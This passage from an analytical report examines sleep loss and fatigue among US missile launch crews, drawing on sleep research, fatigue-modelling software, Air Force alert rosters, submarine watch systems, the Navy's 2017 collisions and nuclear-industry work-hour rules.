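$$1-0.57\,e^{-1/18.2}=0.46 \qquad 0.46\,e^{-2/4.2}=0.29$$

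The last column of the table gives the distance between her sleep pressure and the upper threshold at that hour. A smaller distance means she is sleepier.

| Time | Event | Sleep pressure | Distance from falling asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Wakes at home | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 12:00 | Alert begins | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 00:00 | Goes to bed | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| 02:00 | Alarm wakes her | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 03:00 | Falls asleep again | 0.46 | 0.13 |
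| 05:00 | Takes over the console | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 12:00 | Alert ends | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 15:00 | Driving home | 0.59 | 0.17 |

If nobody had woken her at five, she would have slept until about half past nine. Her sleep pressure at the end of the alert is as high as at a quarter to four on an ordinary afternoon. She is about as close to falling asleep then, and on the drive home, as she was when the alarm woke her at two in the morning.

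These figures probably understate her impairment, because the formulas leave out the time she needs to fall asleep again and the grogginess after each awakening. Four unbroken hours of sleep from one o'clock to five would have left her at 0.27 instead of 0.29, so the interruption makes little difference in the formulas.

The model's predictions are also wrong for some times of day. Bes (2025) points out in *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* that people are sleepier in the afternoon than in the early evening, whereas the simple version predicts the reverse. In *Circadian pacemaker interferes with sleep onset at specific times each day* (1987), Strogatz, Kronauer and Czeisler put the peak of daytime sleepiness in mid-afternoon, when this officer is driving. They also put the hardest time to fall asleep one to three hours before the usual bedtime,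 so an officer who goes to bed early to prepare for a night watch may lie awake.

The model also fits least well for people with severe sleep loss, whose tiredness is the most worrying. Bes cites an experiment in which 14 people slept 4.7 hours in every 28. They were ready to sleep at any hour, and the body clock no longer had its usual effect on their sleep.

### What counts as a lapse

The usual laboratory measure of fatigue is the psychomotor vigilance test. In the standard ten-minute version, a person watches a screen and presses a button to stop a counter that starts at unpredictable intervals, typically of two to ten seconds. A rested person usually responds in about a quarter of a second, and researchers count any response of half a second or longer as a lapse. Practice has little effect on the score, so researchers can repeat the test every two hours for days.

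When people are short of sleep, many of their responses are still quick, but long gaps are scattered among them. Durmer and Dinges, in *Neurocognitive Consequences of Sleep Deprivation*, attribute these lapses to an unstable waking state that sleep repeatedly interrupts. A commander who calls the capsule and gets a sensible answer therefore learns little about how alert the crew will be over the next ten minutes.

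Half a second matters little to a crew with several minutes to act. Longer lapses are more dangerous because a person may skip a line of a checklist or a character of a code. The test measures an ability that this work depends on, but nobody has established how many lapses on the test correspond to one error at a missile console.

### Two weeks of short nights

Many service members are short of sleep before a watch begins. *Sleep in the United States Military* (Good, Brager and colleagues, 2019) cites two military studies in which 72% and 69% of participants slept less than six hours a night. In a national survey, 28% of Americans slept six hours or less. The Department of Defense's *Study on Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Readiness* (2021) concluded that inadequate sleep "appears to be more the rule than the exception" among active-duty personnel. Neither source gives a figure for missile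 crews.

The best-known experiment on repeated short nights is by Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*. They randomly assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept another group awake for three days. Lapses increased daily in the four-hour and six-hour groups. The paper's summary says that six hours or less produced deficits equal to "up to" two nights without sleep, and people often repeat this as a finding about six-hour nights. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* separates the groups. After two weeks, the six-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep, and only the four-hour group had as many as people who had missed two.

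The volunteers mostly failed to notice their own decline. Their ratings of their sleepiness rose at first and then nearly levelled off, while their performance kept getting worse. An officer's assurance that she is used to short nights is therefore poor evidence that she is fit for duty, even if she is accurately reporting how she feels.

The two-process model with its original time constants can't explain a decline in performance that lasts two weeks. In the model, someone who steadily gets six hours of sleep a night moves about nine-tenths of the remaining distance to a new stable level every 24 hours, so performance should settle within two or three days. Skeldon and Dijk suggest that predicting performance may require much slower processes, and a related model uses a time constant of about 45 hours.

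*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes another experiment, with a different result. Its 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group, but the five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed down at first and then seemed to stabilise. One week may have been too short to reveal a slow decline. In both experiments, people on five or six hours performed worse than people who slept enough, but the results differ on whether the damage keeps growing.

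The effects of lost sleep don't depend only on the total hours lost. Spending six hours in bed instead of eight for two weeks means losing 28 hours, while a single sleepless night means losing eight, yet the two had about the same effect on lapses. Van Dongen (2003) notes that researchers had used the phrase "sleep debt" for decades without a well-defined basis. Replying to a critic, Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) argued that the damage comes from accumulated extra time awake, not from the lost sleep. For someone running a watch, this dispute matters less than how long recovery takes. In *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) gave 142 adults five nights of four hours in bed, then one night of between zero and ten hours. Even ten hours did not fully restore their performance.

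### The comparison with alcohol

The Defense Department's study also says that sleep loss can impair people as much as alcohol does. The usual source for this claim is a one-page article in *Nature*, *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid (1997). Forty volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours in one session and, in another, drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10%. Every half hour they also took a computer test of hand-eye coordination in which they followed an unpredictable target. After 17 hours awake, their average score had fallen as far as it did at 0.05% blood alcohol, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, it had fallen as far as it did at 0.10%.

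The result became famous because seventeen hours awake is an ordinary long day, but the volunteers reached that point in the small hours. An officer who gets up at six reaches it at eleven in the evening, when her body clock is still some way from its low point. The experiment can't separate the effect of being awake for a long time from the effect of the time of day.

The comparison also rests on a single task. Williamson and Feyer (2000) gave volunteers a wider set of tests and again found scores comparable to those at a blood-alcohol level of 0.05% after roughly 17 to 19 hours awake, but the number of hours varied by test. Alcohol and sleep loss impair people in different ways, so two people with the same tracking score may make different decisions. The impairment is still serious, because a tired missileer may perform as badly on some tasks as one who has been drinking, and no commander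 would accept the latter. But the comparison does not justify using a blood-alcohol level to describe how well a tired officer can judge a situation.

### Woken to handle a message

Sleep inertia is the temporary impairment that follows waking. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition*, Wertz, Ronda and colleagues (2006) woke nine volunteers after eight hours of sleep, had them add numbers immediately, and kept them awake for the next 26 hours. The volunteers did worse just after waking than at any later time in the study. Most of the impairment passed within about ten minutes, though traces lasted for up to two hours.

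Grogginess tends to last longer when someone wakes from deep sleep. Miller, Matsangas and Kenney (2012), in *The Role of Sleep in the Military*, explain that deep sleep comes mostly in the first half of the night, and that people who are short of sleep drop into it quickly. The officer in the example is short of sleep and still in the first half of the night when the alarm wakes her at two. A nap can therefore make her less capable in the first few minutes after waking but more capable an hour later.

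A missile crew has some protection because one officer is always awake and can start handling a message while the other wakes up fully. But a step that needs both officers can go no faster than the slower one. The officer who has just woken is also a weaker check on the other than at any other time in the alert.

Senior officials have less protection from sleep inertia. An emergency conference at half past two in the morning would bring in people straight from bed, possibly including the president. He might have less than ten minutes to decide, and inertia is at its worst for roughly that long after waking. None of the published experiments tested people who had just learned that missiles might be on the way. Fear would probably wake officials faster, but we don't know whether it would also restore their judgement.

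### Attention suffers more clearly than judgement

The most useful summary of the laboratory evidence is Lim and Dinges (2010), *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, which pooled 70 articles on people who had missed up to two nights of sleep. Sleep loss had its largest effect on lapses of simple attention. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations, which means the average sleepless volunteer did worse than about 78% of rested ones. For accuracy on reasoning tests, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations, so the average sleepless volunteer did worse than about 55% of rested ones, a difference small enough to have arisen by chance.

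This is hard to reconcile with the earlier review by Durmer and Dinges, which listed working memory and some kinds of complex thinking among the abilities most vulnerable to sleep loss. Lowe, Safati and Hall (2017) pooled studies of shortened sleep and found moderate effects on both sustained attention and executive function, the control of one's own thinking. They found too little evidence to settle whether short sleep makes people decide impulsively.

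Reasoning may survive a lost night fairly well, or it may only appear to because reasoning tests are short, interesting and require the same kind of thinking throughout. Harrison and Horne (1999) gave ten volunteers both a standard reasoning test and a business game in which conditions kept changing. After about 32 to 36 hours awake, the volunteers did as well as ever on the test, but their play in the game collapsed because they kept to plans that no longer worked. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015) taught volunteers which numbers to respond to and then reversed the rule. People who had been awake for more than two days had great trouble adapting, despite feedback that their responses were wrong.

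Both experiments were small and used more sleep loss than a normal alert involves, but they are still the most relevant to judging an alarm. Reading a checklist correctly does little to help an officer who has decided that an attack is real and can't change her mind when the radars show nothing.

The evidence on risk-taking is mixed. In some gambling experiments, sleep-deprived people chased gains and paid less attention to losses, while in others their behaviour changed little. The effect also seems to depend on the game, so it is unwise to predict that a tired officer would be rash or timid.

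Only a few studies deal with moral judgement. The closest to military work is by Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), who gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets a questionnaire about moral dilemmas, once when rested and once during an exercise, after several days of very little sleep. The tired cadets reasoned less from principles and more from rules. In a launch officer, relying on rules helps when the order is genuine and the procedure fits, but it could be disastrous in a situation the rules do not cover. The questionnaire recorded how cadets justified their answers, not what they would do, and the exercise involved other strains besides lost sleep.

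Miller and colleagues report that people in the armed forces often dismiss laboratory findings because they believe a serviceman's motivation will make up for lost sleep. Motivation can help for a while, but volunteers in these experiments were often trying hard too. In the study of individual differences described below, the researchers told people to make an extra effort to keep up their performance, and they still had lapses.

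### How much people differ

Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. Two sessions followed a week of 12 hours a night in bed, and the third followed a week of six hours a night. They compared the two sessions that followed the 12-hour nights to see whether the same people did badly both times.

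Stable differences between people explained about 67% of the variation in lapses. The typical difference between people was about 17 lapses on a 20-minute test, while one person's results typically varied by about 12 from one session to the other. A single bad test is therefore only a moderate guide to someone's vulnerability. The researchers could not predict this vulnerability from age, sex, usual sleep or personality.

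Vulnerability to sleep loss also depended on what was measured. The people who felt sleepiest were not always those with the most lapses, and those with the most lapses were not always worst at mental arithmetic. Commanders who staff night work with volunteers who feel fine on little sleep would therefore be selecting partly for the wrong quality. Choosing people on reaction time alone would be equally risky if the job is to interpret a confusing display.

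### Fatigue-prediction software

Skeldon and Dijk write that all current fatigue-risk models draw to some degree on sleep pressure and the body clock. SAFTE-FAST, which airlines and the US armed forces have used, is one of the best known. Steven Hursh and colleagues set out its workings in *Fatigue models for applied research in warfighting* (2004). It treats a person's capacity to perform as a reservoir that drains during wakefulness and refills during sleep. The predicted effectiveness, as a percentage, is

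$$E = 100\,\frac{R}{2880} + C + I$$

where R is the amount left in the reservoir, C is an adjustment for the time of day, and I is a deduction for sleep inertia that fades over two hours. Each waking minute drains half a unit. An officer who gets up with a full reservoir at 06:00 has used 540 units by midnight and stands at 81% before the other two terms. Sleep refills the reservoir faster when it is emptier and when the body clock favours sleep. On a steady run of moderately short nights, the prediction settles at a lower level, as performance did in the five-hour and seven-hour groups.

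A planner enters a roster and the software plots predicted effectiveness hour by hour, showing any low points before anyone works the shift. Some evidence suggests that these low points matter outside the laboratory. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006) applied the model to the work histories of American railway crews who had been in accidents. Accidents caused by human error became more likely as predicted effectiveness fell, but accidents with other causes showed no such trend.

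The forecast's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the sleep record. Unless people wear a sleep monitor or keep a diary, the software estimates their sleep from their duty hours. A missile crew's roster shows a 24-hour alert, but not an alarm at two in the morning or how the two officers divided the night.

Even with a perfect sleep record, the standard model would predict only average performance for people with that record. If people on a roster had 20 lapses on average, with the spread found in the 2004 experiment, about one in six would have 37 or more. The model would give two officers in the same capsule the same score if they had slept the same number of hours, although one might be close to normal and the other barely able to keep watch. A roster that keeps average performance above some safe level can still put the second officer on duty every week.

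Good and colleagues describe 2B-Alert, a newer military tool designed to give predictions early enough for people to act on them. Its developers have built a version that uses a person's vigilance tests to tailor the predictions to them. This addresses differences between people but requires regular testing. The tool still predicts reaction times, however, so a commander would have to decide separately how far to trust a tired officer's reading of an ambiguous warning.

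## Set duty hours and protect sleep

Fatigue software can compare rosters, but a commander still has to draw them up using the officers available. Since 2007 the US Air Force has tried three patterns for its missile crews: a 24-hour alert for two people, a 72-hour alert for three, and a week-long posting for three or four. Concerns about fuel, staffing and a pandemic prompted the changes at least as much as concerns about sleep, and measurements of how the crews coped were published only for the latest change.

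### One day, three days and back again

For most of the missile force's history, officers worked a three-day cycle: a day on alert, a day to travel back and a day off. *Malmstrom first to launch missile squadron deployments to missile complex* explains that officers could lose the day off to training or a commander's meeting. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, stood eight alerts a month. Eight cycles took 24 days, so about six remained for leave, illness and everything else.

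In 2007, the Air Force began sending out missile crews of three officers for 72 hours at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Shift Model for Missileers*. Two of them had to be in the capsule at any time, while the third could sleep, wash or exercise in the building above (Knee, 2008, *72 vs. 24*). Planners first considered putting two commanders in each crew but settled on one. Colonel Michael Vaughn, the missile force's head of operations, told the magazine that the middle-ranking officer would therefore have to qualify to run the capsule while the commander was upstairs.

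The Air Force went back to two-person, 24-hour alerts on 1 May 2008. Major General Roger Burg, who commanded the missile force, said the 72-hour alerts had cut driving by almost two million miles and the fuel bill by nearly half, but had not saved staff as planned. The arithmetic for one capsule over three days suggests why. On 24-hour alerts, six officers each spend a day in the field and a day travelling back, for a total of 12 officer-days. On 72-hour alerts, three officers each spend three days in the field and one travelling back, which is also 12 officer-days. Adding a third crew member used up all the time saved on travel. Burg added that training and evaluation had suffered and that the force no longer had enough people to run the schedule.

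He also argued that the job needs "a level of alertness and split-second decision making" that is hard to sustain for 72 hours without more staff. One captain told Knee that three busy days in a confined space wear down attention, though he had stood few 24-hour alerts himself. The longer alert did help sleep in one way, because officers had a bed above ground. After the change, both officers had to stay in the capsule until their relief arrived, and the one resting was a few feet from the console.

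Air Force rules let one officer in a launch capsule nap at a time, but both must be awake whenever the blast door is open, so the crew has to wake the sleeper every time someone comes in or out. An Associated Press report summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine described two incidents in 2013, at Minot and Malmstrom, in which crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force had to punish the four officers to enforce the rule, and it did. But schedulers should also count the awakenings the rule requires when estimating how much an officer will sleep.

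### Seven days on, seven to recover, seven to train

The week-long posting began as a precaution against COVID-19. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at first sent people to the missile field for 14 days at a time, to match the virus's incubation period, and later shortened this to seven. In August 2020 one of its three missile squadrons became the first to staff every launch control centre on the base's territory for a week before another squadron took over. After its week, each squadron had several days off and a week of training and planning.

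Officers liked knowing their schedule months ahead. Martin's *ICBM Deployments* quotes a crew commander at Minot, which had adopted a similar three-week cycle, as saying she could now plan the next six months. She also said there were "mixed views", because parents had to find childcare for a whole week. These accounts come from Air Force public affairs offices and mostly quote commanders, so they are better evidence of the change's purpose than of its effects.

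### What the Malmstrom study measured

The *Silver Lining Study* (*Military Medicine*, 2024) is the main attempt to measure the effects. Malmstrom's missile operations and medical groups studied their own crews during nine months of pandemic duty. In a health survey earlier in 2020, 76% of responding missileers said they struggled to be rested for duty, and 29% said they never felt adequately rested.

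Crews tried three shift patterns within the longer postings: 24 hours on and 24 off, 16 on and 8 off, and 12 on and 12 off. If two officers must always be in the capsule, each member of a three-person crew must average 16 hours a day there, and each member of a four-person crew 12. The 16-hour shift therefore suits crews of three, and the other two patterns suit crews of four. Over the same months, the base changed the crews' working environment and taught them about fatigue, nutrition, fitness and how to prepare for lost sleep.

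The study recommends seven days on alert, seven of recovery and seven of training and administration, with a crew of four, or three when there is less to do. It considers seven days the longest safe posting because fatigue from the task began between the eighth and tenth days. It found no single best shift length. Officers took psychomotor vigilance tests, which measure reaction time, before and after their shifts, and the study concluded from the results that the crews were safe to operate.

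The other results look impressive. Between the first month and the last, short medical exclusions from alert duty fell by 74.6% and long ones by 79.2%. Officers also missed 86% fewer alerts (duty periods) per month. In a repeat survey in 2021, the share of officers who wanted to leave the service had fallen by 7%, and sleep, fatigue and health no longer appeared among their concerns.

The 86% fall in missed alerts may overstate the improvement, because officers on week-long postings start fewer alerts. Malmstrom has 15 launch control centres, five for each of its three squadrons (Malmstrom Air Force Base). With two-person, 24-hour alerts, 30 officers start an alert every day, making 900 officer starts in a 30-day month. With week-long postings, the monthly total is about 193 for crews of three and 257 for crews of four, a reduction of 71% to 79%. If the study counted a week's posting as one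 alert and used the old cycle as its baseline, an 86% fall in the monthly total of missed alerts means that an officer's chance of missing a given alert still fell by between 35% and 51%. If it counted days on alert, the 86% needs no such correction.

Medical exclusions have a similar problem. An officer on the old cycle who was ill for four days would almost certainly miss an alert, but one who fell ill during the new schedule's recovery week might need no exclusion. This keeps posts filled, but it doesn't show that officers were healthier or better rested.

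The base changed several things at once and kept no comparison group on the old schedule, so the results can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of the better conditions or the training. The early months of the pandemic were also an unusually bad starting point, and things might have improved under any roster as crews got used to the new arrangements. The authors were assessing a policy that their own units had introduced and wanted to keep. The recommendation may still be right, but the percentages are a poor guide to what another base should expect. The Air Force has three missile bases and could have moved them to the new schedule a few months apart, using those still waiting as a comparison.

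The vigilance tests also provide little evidence about the hours that matter most. A test at each end of a shift can miss a low point in the middle, which for many shifts includes the early morning. Average scores would also hide any officer who copes badly with lost sleep.

Studies of air ambulance crews offer some support for week-long duty. *Sleep and Sleepiness Measured by Diaries and Actigraphy* followed Norwegian and Austrian helicopter pilots who were on call around the clock for seven days. The pilots reported sleeping more than six hours a night on average, and neither their sleep nor their sleepiness changed much over the week. *Sleepiness among personnel in the Norwegian Air Ambulance Service* found that crews' reaction times did not slow over the working week, though crews felt sleepiest at midnight. The paper cautions that the novelty of the test might have made crews more alert.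 The comparison with missile crews is also limited because pilots on call can sleep through a quiet night, while someone in a missile capsule must stay awake even when nothing happens.

### What missileers said in 2026

*Perceptions of the Effects of Launch Control Center Environmental Exposures* (Ramie, 2026), a doctoral study at Liberty University, is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews no longer worry about sleep. Ramie collected 139 online questionnaires from missile officers, and interviewed and surveyed 17 people in more depth. The ten themes she drew from their accounts included the consequences of disrupted sleep, pervasive stress, inadequate medical support and a "culture of silence".

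Her sample can show that some officers have these problems, but not how many. She chose the 17 interviewees deliberately, which is a sensible way to learn about an experience but makes it hard to estimate how common it is. Officers who were worried about their health may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire, particularly because it covered possible exposure to carcinogens as well as sleep. The answers are the officers' perceptions rather than measurements of their sleep or performance.

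Both studies can be right. Officers might have slept better in 2021 than in 2020 but still slept badly, or the benefits might have faded once the pandemic effort ended. The Malmstrom officers were also answering their own base's survey, and people may admit less to an employer than to an outsider. Ramie recommends dedicated sleep studies of missileers. A few weeks of wrist monitoring and vigilance tests at two bases would settle more than another survey.

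### Which schedule crews work now

The seven-day rotation is probably still in use, but the public evidence is limited. The Malmstrom study reports that the base kept the rotation after the pandemic and that all the Air Force's missile operations groups adjusted their schedules to match the study's findings. The latest clear account is MilitarySpot's *crew controls montana missile alert facility*, which describes a "typical weeklong posting" at Malmstrom in March 2023.

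Caldwell's account of a Malmstrom capsule in 2026 mentions a 24-hour vigil by two officers, which sounds like the old system but would also fit a week-long posting in which two pairs relieve each other every 24 hours. An official photograph of a handover that April doesn't settle the matter, because crews hand over in the same way under both systems. The difference matters for judging the present risk from fatigue, because officers under the old system drive home after their 24 hours, while those on a week-long posting go upstairs to bed and start another 24-hour shift the next day.

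### Submarines and the 18-hour day

For decades American submariners lived on an 18-hour day, with six hours on watch and twelve off. A sailor whose first watch began at 6 a.m. would start the next three at midnight, 6 p.m. and noon, then return to 6 a.m. on the fourth day. Bedtime shifted in the same way. The body clock cannot adjust to such a schedule, and *Sleeping under the Ocean*, a study of a French missile submarine, cites evidence that American crews' bodies did not follow the 18-hour cycle.

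The US Navy has since moved its submarines to a 24-hour cycle, a change covered in the review *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* (Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero, 2026). Three groups take turns on eight-hour watches, so each sailor still spends eight hours in 24 on watch and the Navy needs no extra crew. The drawback is that one group always has the night watch. Because there is no daylight on a submarine, that group can in principle live on a permanently shifted day, which a missileer who drives home in daylight to a family can't do.

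The French study found that submariners kept stable patterns of sleep and waking throughout a patrol of about 70 days, which suggests that fatigue does not always become unsafe after a week on duty. The seven-day limit from Malmstrom probably reflects the conditions in which its crews worked, perhaps including the 16 hours a day that a three-person crew had to spend in the capsule.

British crews now face much longer patrols. The Royal Navy always keeps at least one of its four Trident missile submarines at sea. Patrols used to last two or three months, but repairs and refits have left fewer boats to share the work. In March 2025 one returned after 204 days, which Prucka and colleagues give as the longest military submarine mission to date. A good watch schedule can protect a night's sleep, but it can't shorten months of confinement. The British government has published no figures on crew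 performance during these patrols. Medical records may not show much either, because in one study that Prucka and colleagues cite, sailors rarely sought treatment for sleep disturbance even though it was among the most common complaints on patrol.

### The 2017 collisions

Two collisions in 2017 led the US Navy to treat sleep as a safety problem on its surface ships. The destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June, killing seven sailors. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore at about 5:24 a.m. on 21 August, killing ten. Both collisions happened during the hours when the body clock most strongly promotes sleep.

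The Navy's investigation of the *Fitzgerald* collision, published that November, found that the ship's leaders had let the previous day's schedule tire the crew and had not weighed the risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the Navy's poor management of fatigue among the contributing causes. The board also found fatigue on the *McCain*'s bridge.

Fatigue was not the main explanation for either accident. The *Fitzgerald*'s officers failed to take avoiding action in time and communicated badly with one another. On the *McCain*, sailors with little training on the steering system transferred control between consoles without realising it, and the helmsman believed he had lost steering. Rested sailors with the same training might have made the same mistake. They might also have recovered from it sooner, since severe sleep loss seems to impair the ability to adapt to a changed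 situation, but two accidents are too few to establish this.

After the collisions, the commander of the Navy's surface forces ordered every ship to adopt a watch schedule based on the body clock by the end of 2017. Shattuck, Matsangas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Crew Endurance Training Program for the US Navy* that the order let each ship choose its own schedule because crews and workloads differ. Their earlier studies on Navy ships had found that such schedules improved sailors' performance and mood. They then trained more than 1,160 sailors and marines to use them. Most liked the course, but that doesn't show that they slept longer afterwards. The researchers also point out that drills, extra duties and interruptions can use up sleeping time even when the watch schedule is good.

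The problem persists nine years after the collisions. *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 16,000 sailors conducted between 2021 and 2024. Exhaustion and stress appeared to be normal across the Navy, and worse on some types of ship than on others. The survey covered destroyers, cruisers and several smaller classes but left out aircraft carriers.

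A survey taken at one moment can't prove the value of napping, although Seck writes that this study appears to. Sailors may nap because their ship manages rest well or because they slept badly the night before, and the study's title calls naps both a sign of fatigue management and a "risk marker". Only an experiment that gave some crews protected time for naps, and others none, could separate the two explanations. John Cordle, a retired Navy captain, argues that the Navy needs something broader than watch schedules and naps. Cordle (2026), in *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, counts fatigue among the causes of both 2017 collisions and of a 2025 collision involving the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, and says the Navy still lacks an overall fatigue programme.

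### A legal limit on tired operators

The American nuclear power industry has fixed limits on working hours that a busy manager cannot simply set aside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted them in 2008 in Part 26, Subpart I, of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover reactor operators, guards, fire crews and some maintenance staff, who may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. These workers must have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing to a different shift pattern, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Employers must also either provide a minimum number of days off or keep average hours to 54 a week over a period of up to six weeks. Looser rules on days off apply during planned shutdowns.

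A plant can exceed the limits only if a senior manager decides it is necessary to prevent or deal with a threat to safety or security. A supervisor must also assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. Plants must report their use of these waivers to the regulator. Staff can declare themselves too tired to work, but this helps little if they are reluctant to do so.

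None of the shift patterns tried at Malmstrom would meet these limits if every hour in the capsule counted as work:

| Pattern over a seven-day posting | Crew needed | Hours each in the capsule | Reactor limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on, 12 off | 4 | 84 | 72 hours in seven days |
| 16 on, 8 off | 3 | 112 | 26 hours in 48; 72 hours in seven days; 10-hour break |
| 24 on, 24 off | 4 | 72 or 96 | 16 hours in 24; for half the crew, 72 hours in seven days |

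The rule lets employers exclude from work hours breaks in which a worker has a reasonable opportunity to sleep and somewhere suitable to do it. If two officers in a capsule split the time evenly, so that one is always awake and the other can sleep, each works half the hours in the table. The 12-hour and 24-hour patterns would then comply, but the 16-hour pattern would still leave only eight hours between shifts. The old 24-hour alert would pass the daily test if an officer had eight hours for sleep, but several missileers have described rest periods as short as four. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether a bed behind a curtain, in a room full of alarms, counts as somewhere suitable to sleep.

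The week-long rotation does better when hours are averaged over a longer period. Over three weeks, an officer in a crew of three would spend 112 hours in the capsule, a week at home and perhaps 40 hours in training. That averages about 51 hours a week, which is below the 54-hour ceiling even if rest in the capsule is counted as work. But a regulator who looked only at the average would approve a posting that required 16 hours a day for seven days, which is why the reactor rules also set limits over one day and two days.

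The reactor rules have weaknesses as a model. They limit working hours but don't guarantee sleep. An operator with an hour's commute each way has at most eight hours at home in a ten-hour break. The rules also allow a 12-hour night shift on the same terms as a 12-hour day shift. Their main advantage for a missile force would be that someone would have to make and record a decision each time a crew worked past the limit, and the records would show how often that happened.

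### The scheduler's choices

The next table compares the patterns for one capsule over three weeks. It counts only crew changes from the base, not those between officers already at the site.

| Pattern | Crew changes | Officer-days in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour alert, crew of two | 21 | 42 |
| 72-hour alert, crew of three | 7 | 63 |
| Seven-day posting, crew of three | 3 | 63 |
| Seven-day posting, crew of four | 3 | 84 |

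Longer postings mean fewer journeys. Malmstrom's 490th Missile Squadron has the base's most distant sites, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, says the squadron's crews spend several hours a day driving to and from them. Officers on 24-hour alerts make the return trip up to ten times a month, each time after a broken night, compared with once every three weeks on the seven-day rotation. A missileer's tiredness is much more likely to cause a fatal road accident than a nuclear one, so the reduction in driving is by itself a strong argument for the longer posting. The argument would be stronger still if the Air Force drove crews home or let them sleep before leaving.

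Fewer crew changes also mean fewer chances to lose information at a handover, but the advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Officers who work 12 hours on and 12 off still hand over to each other twice a day. They may do it more casually than strangers would, and nobody with a fresh view of the equipment arrives for a week, whereas a new crew arrived every day under the old 24-hour alert.

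The evidence favours 12 hours on and 12 off for a crew of four. This gives each person a sleeping period at the same time every day, which neither of the longer shifts does as well. A 24-hour shift puts everyone on duty through alternate nights. A 16-hour shift leaves eight hours for eating, washing and sleeping, and with a crew of three, one officer can always have the night off only if another never does. The 12-hour pattern shares the submarine's problem of a permanent night crew, whose officers will probably need part of the recovery week to get back to normal hours. The Malmstrom paper suggests that the rotation could work with any of the three shift lengths, so on its account the choice between them would be secondary.

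Adding a fourth crew member takes more officers than improving the shift pattern. Long-haul airlines face the same choice, and *Fatigue during Long-Haul Flights of Different Crew Compositions* found that pilots in crews of six and eight got long periods of unbroken sleep on board, while crews of four needed more attention. At Malmstrom, three squadrons taking turns at 15 capsules need 135 officers for crews of three and 180 for crews of four. The old cycle, with each officer working eight alerts a month, needed about 113. An unofficial and undated account, rotorheadsrus.us' *341st Operations Group*, puts the number of missileers there at more than 200. If that is still roughly right, crews of four would leave only about 20 people to cover illness, leave and instruction.

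A recovery period works only if commanders don't schedule other duties during it. Under the old cycle they were constantly tempted to schedule training on the day off, and the separate training week removes much of the need. Advice to individuals is a weak substitute for protected time off. Robertson's *Mighty Ninety takes aim at fatigue, sleep deprivation* reports that, during a sleep-awareness week at F.E. Warren, a safety officer said leaders must make sure their troops get at least seven hours a night. The base's tips, such as darkening the bedroom and avoiding caffeine for five hours before bed, are good, but an officer who has to be at a console at three in the morning can't follow most of them.

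Staff shortages put pressure on any duty schedule. When the Air Force withdrew the certification of 92 Malmstrom missileers during a cheating scandal in 2014, it raised the load on the others from eight alerts a month to ten, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and brought some officers back from headquarters jobs. On a three-day cycle, ten alerts fill a 30-day month, so an officer who lost a day off to training or illness had no spare day in which to recover.

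Bad weather can also prolong a single crew's duty. *Weather keeps missileers on alert for 72 hours* (Fales) describes two officers at Minot who planned for two days on alert and stayed for three because their relief could not reach them. Their commanders extended the alert by 12 hours at a time, and one of the officers found not knowing when it would end the hardest part. Afterwards each received a small metal pin marked "72". It would be better for commanders to set a maximum in advance and decide what happens when a crew reaches it. They might keep a reserve crew near the sites when storms are likely, or send a third officer with every crew in winter. They could also close a capsule for the night, since the five capsules in a squadron can take over one another's missiles, though this would leave the squadron with one fewer backup.

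## Reduce sound, surplus alarms and competing duties

A good duty roster lets operators start their shift rested, but how well they keep watch also depends on what they can hear, how many alarms they have to deal with and what other work they have to do at the same time.

### How sound harms a watch

Acoustic noise masks other sounds, most strongly those of a similar pitch. An officer in a loud room may hear a colleague speak but not make out the words. Noise also distracts people, especially when it contains speech, and disturbs the sleep of those off watch.

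Designers usually overcome masking by making alarms louder, which makes them more likely to wake people sleeping nearby. Under ISO 7731, the international standard for audible danger signals, an alarm should generally be at least 15 decibels above the background. In a room where fans produce 65 decibels of noise, the alarm has to reach about 80, but if engineers quieten the room to 50, an alarm of 65 is enough. In a review for the World Health Organization, Basner and McGuire (2018) found that each 10-decibel rise in the peak sound of passing traffic inside a bedroom increased the odds of waking by about 35%. If the same held for alarms, the odds of waking a sleeper would be more than 50% higher with the 80-decibel alarm than with the 65-decibel one.

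### What the experiments found

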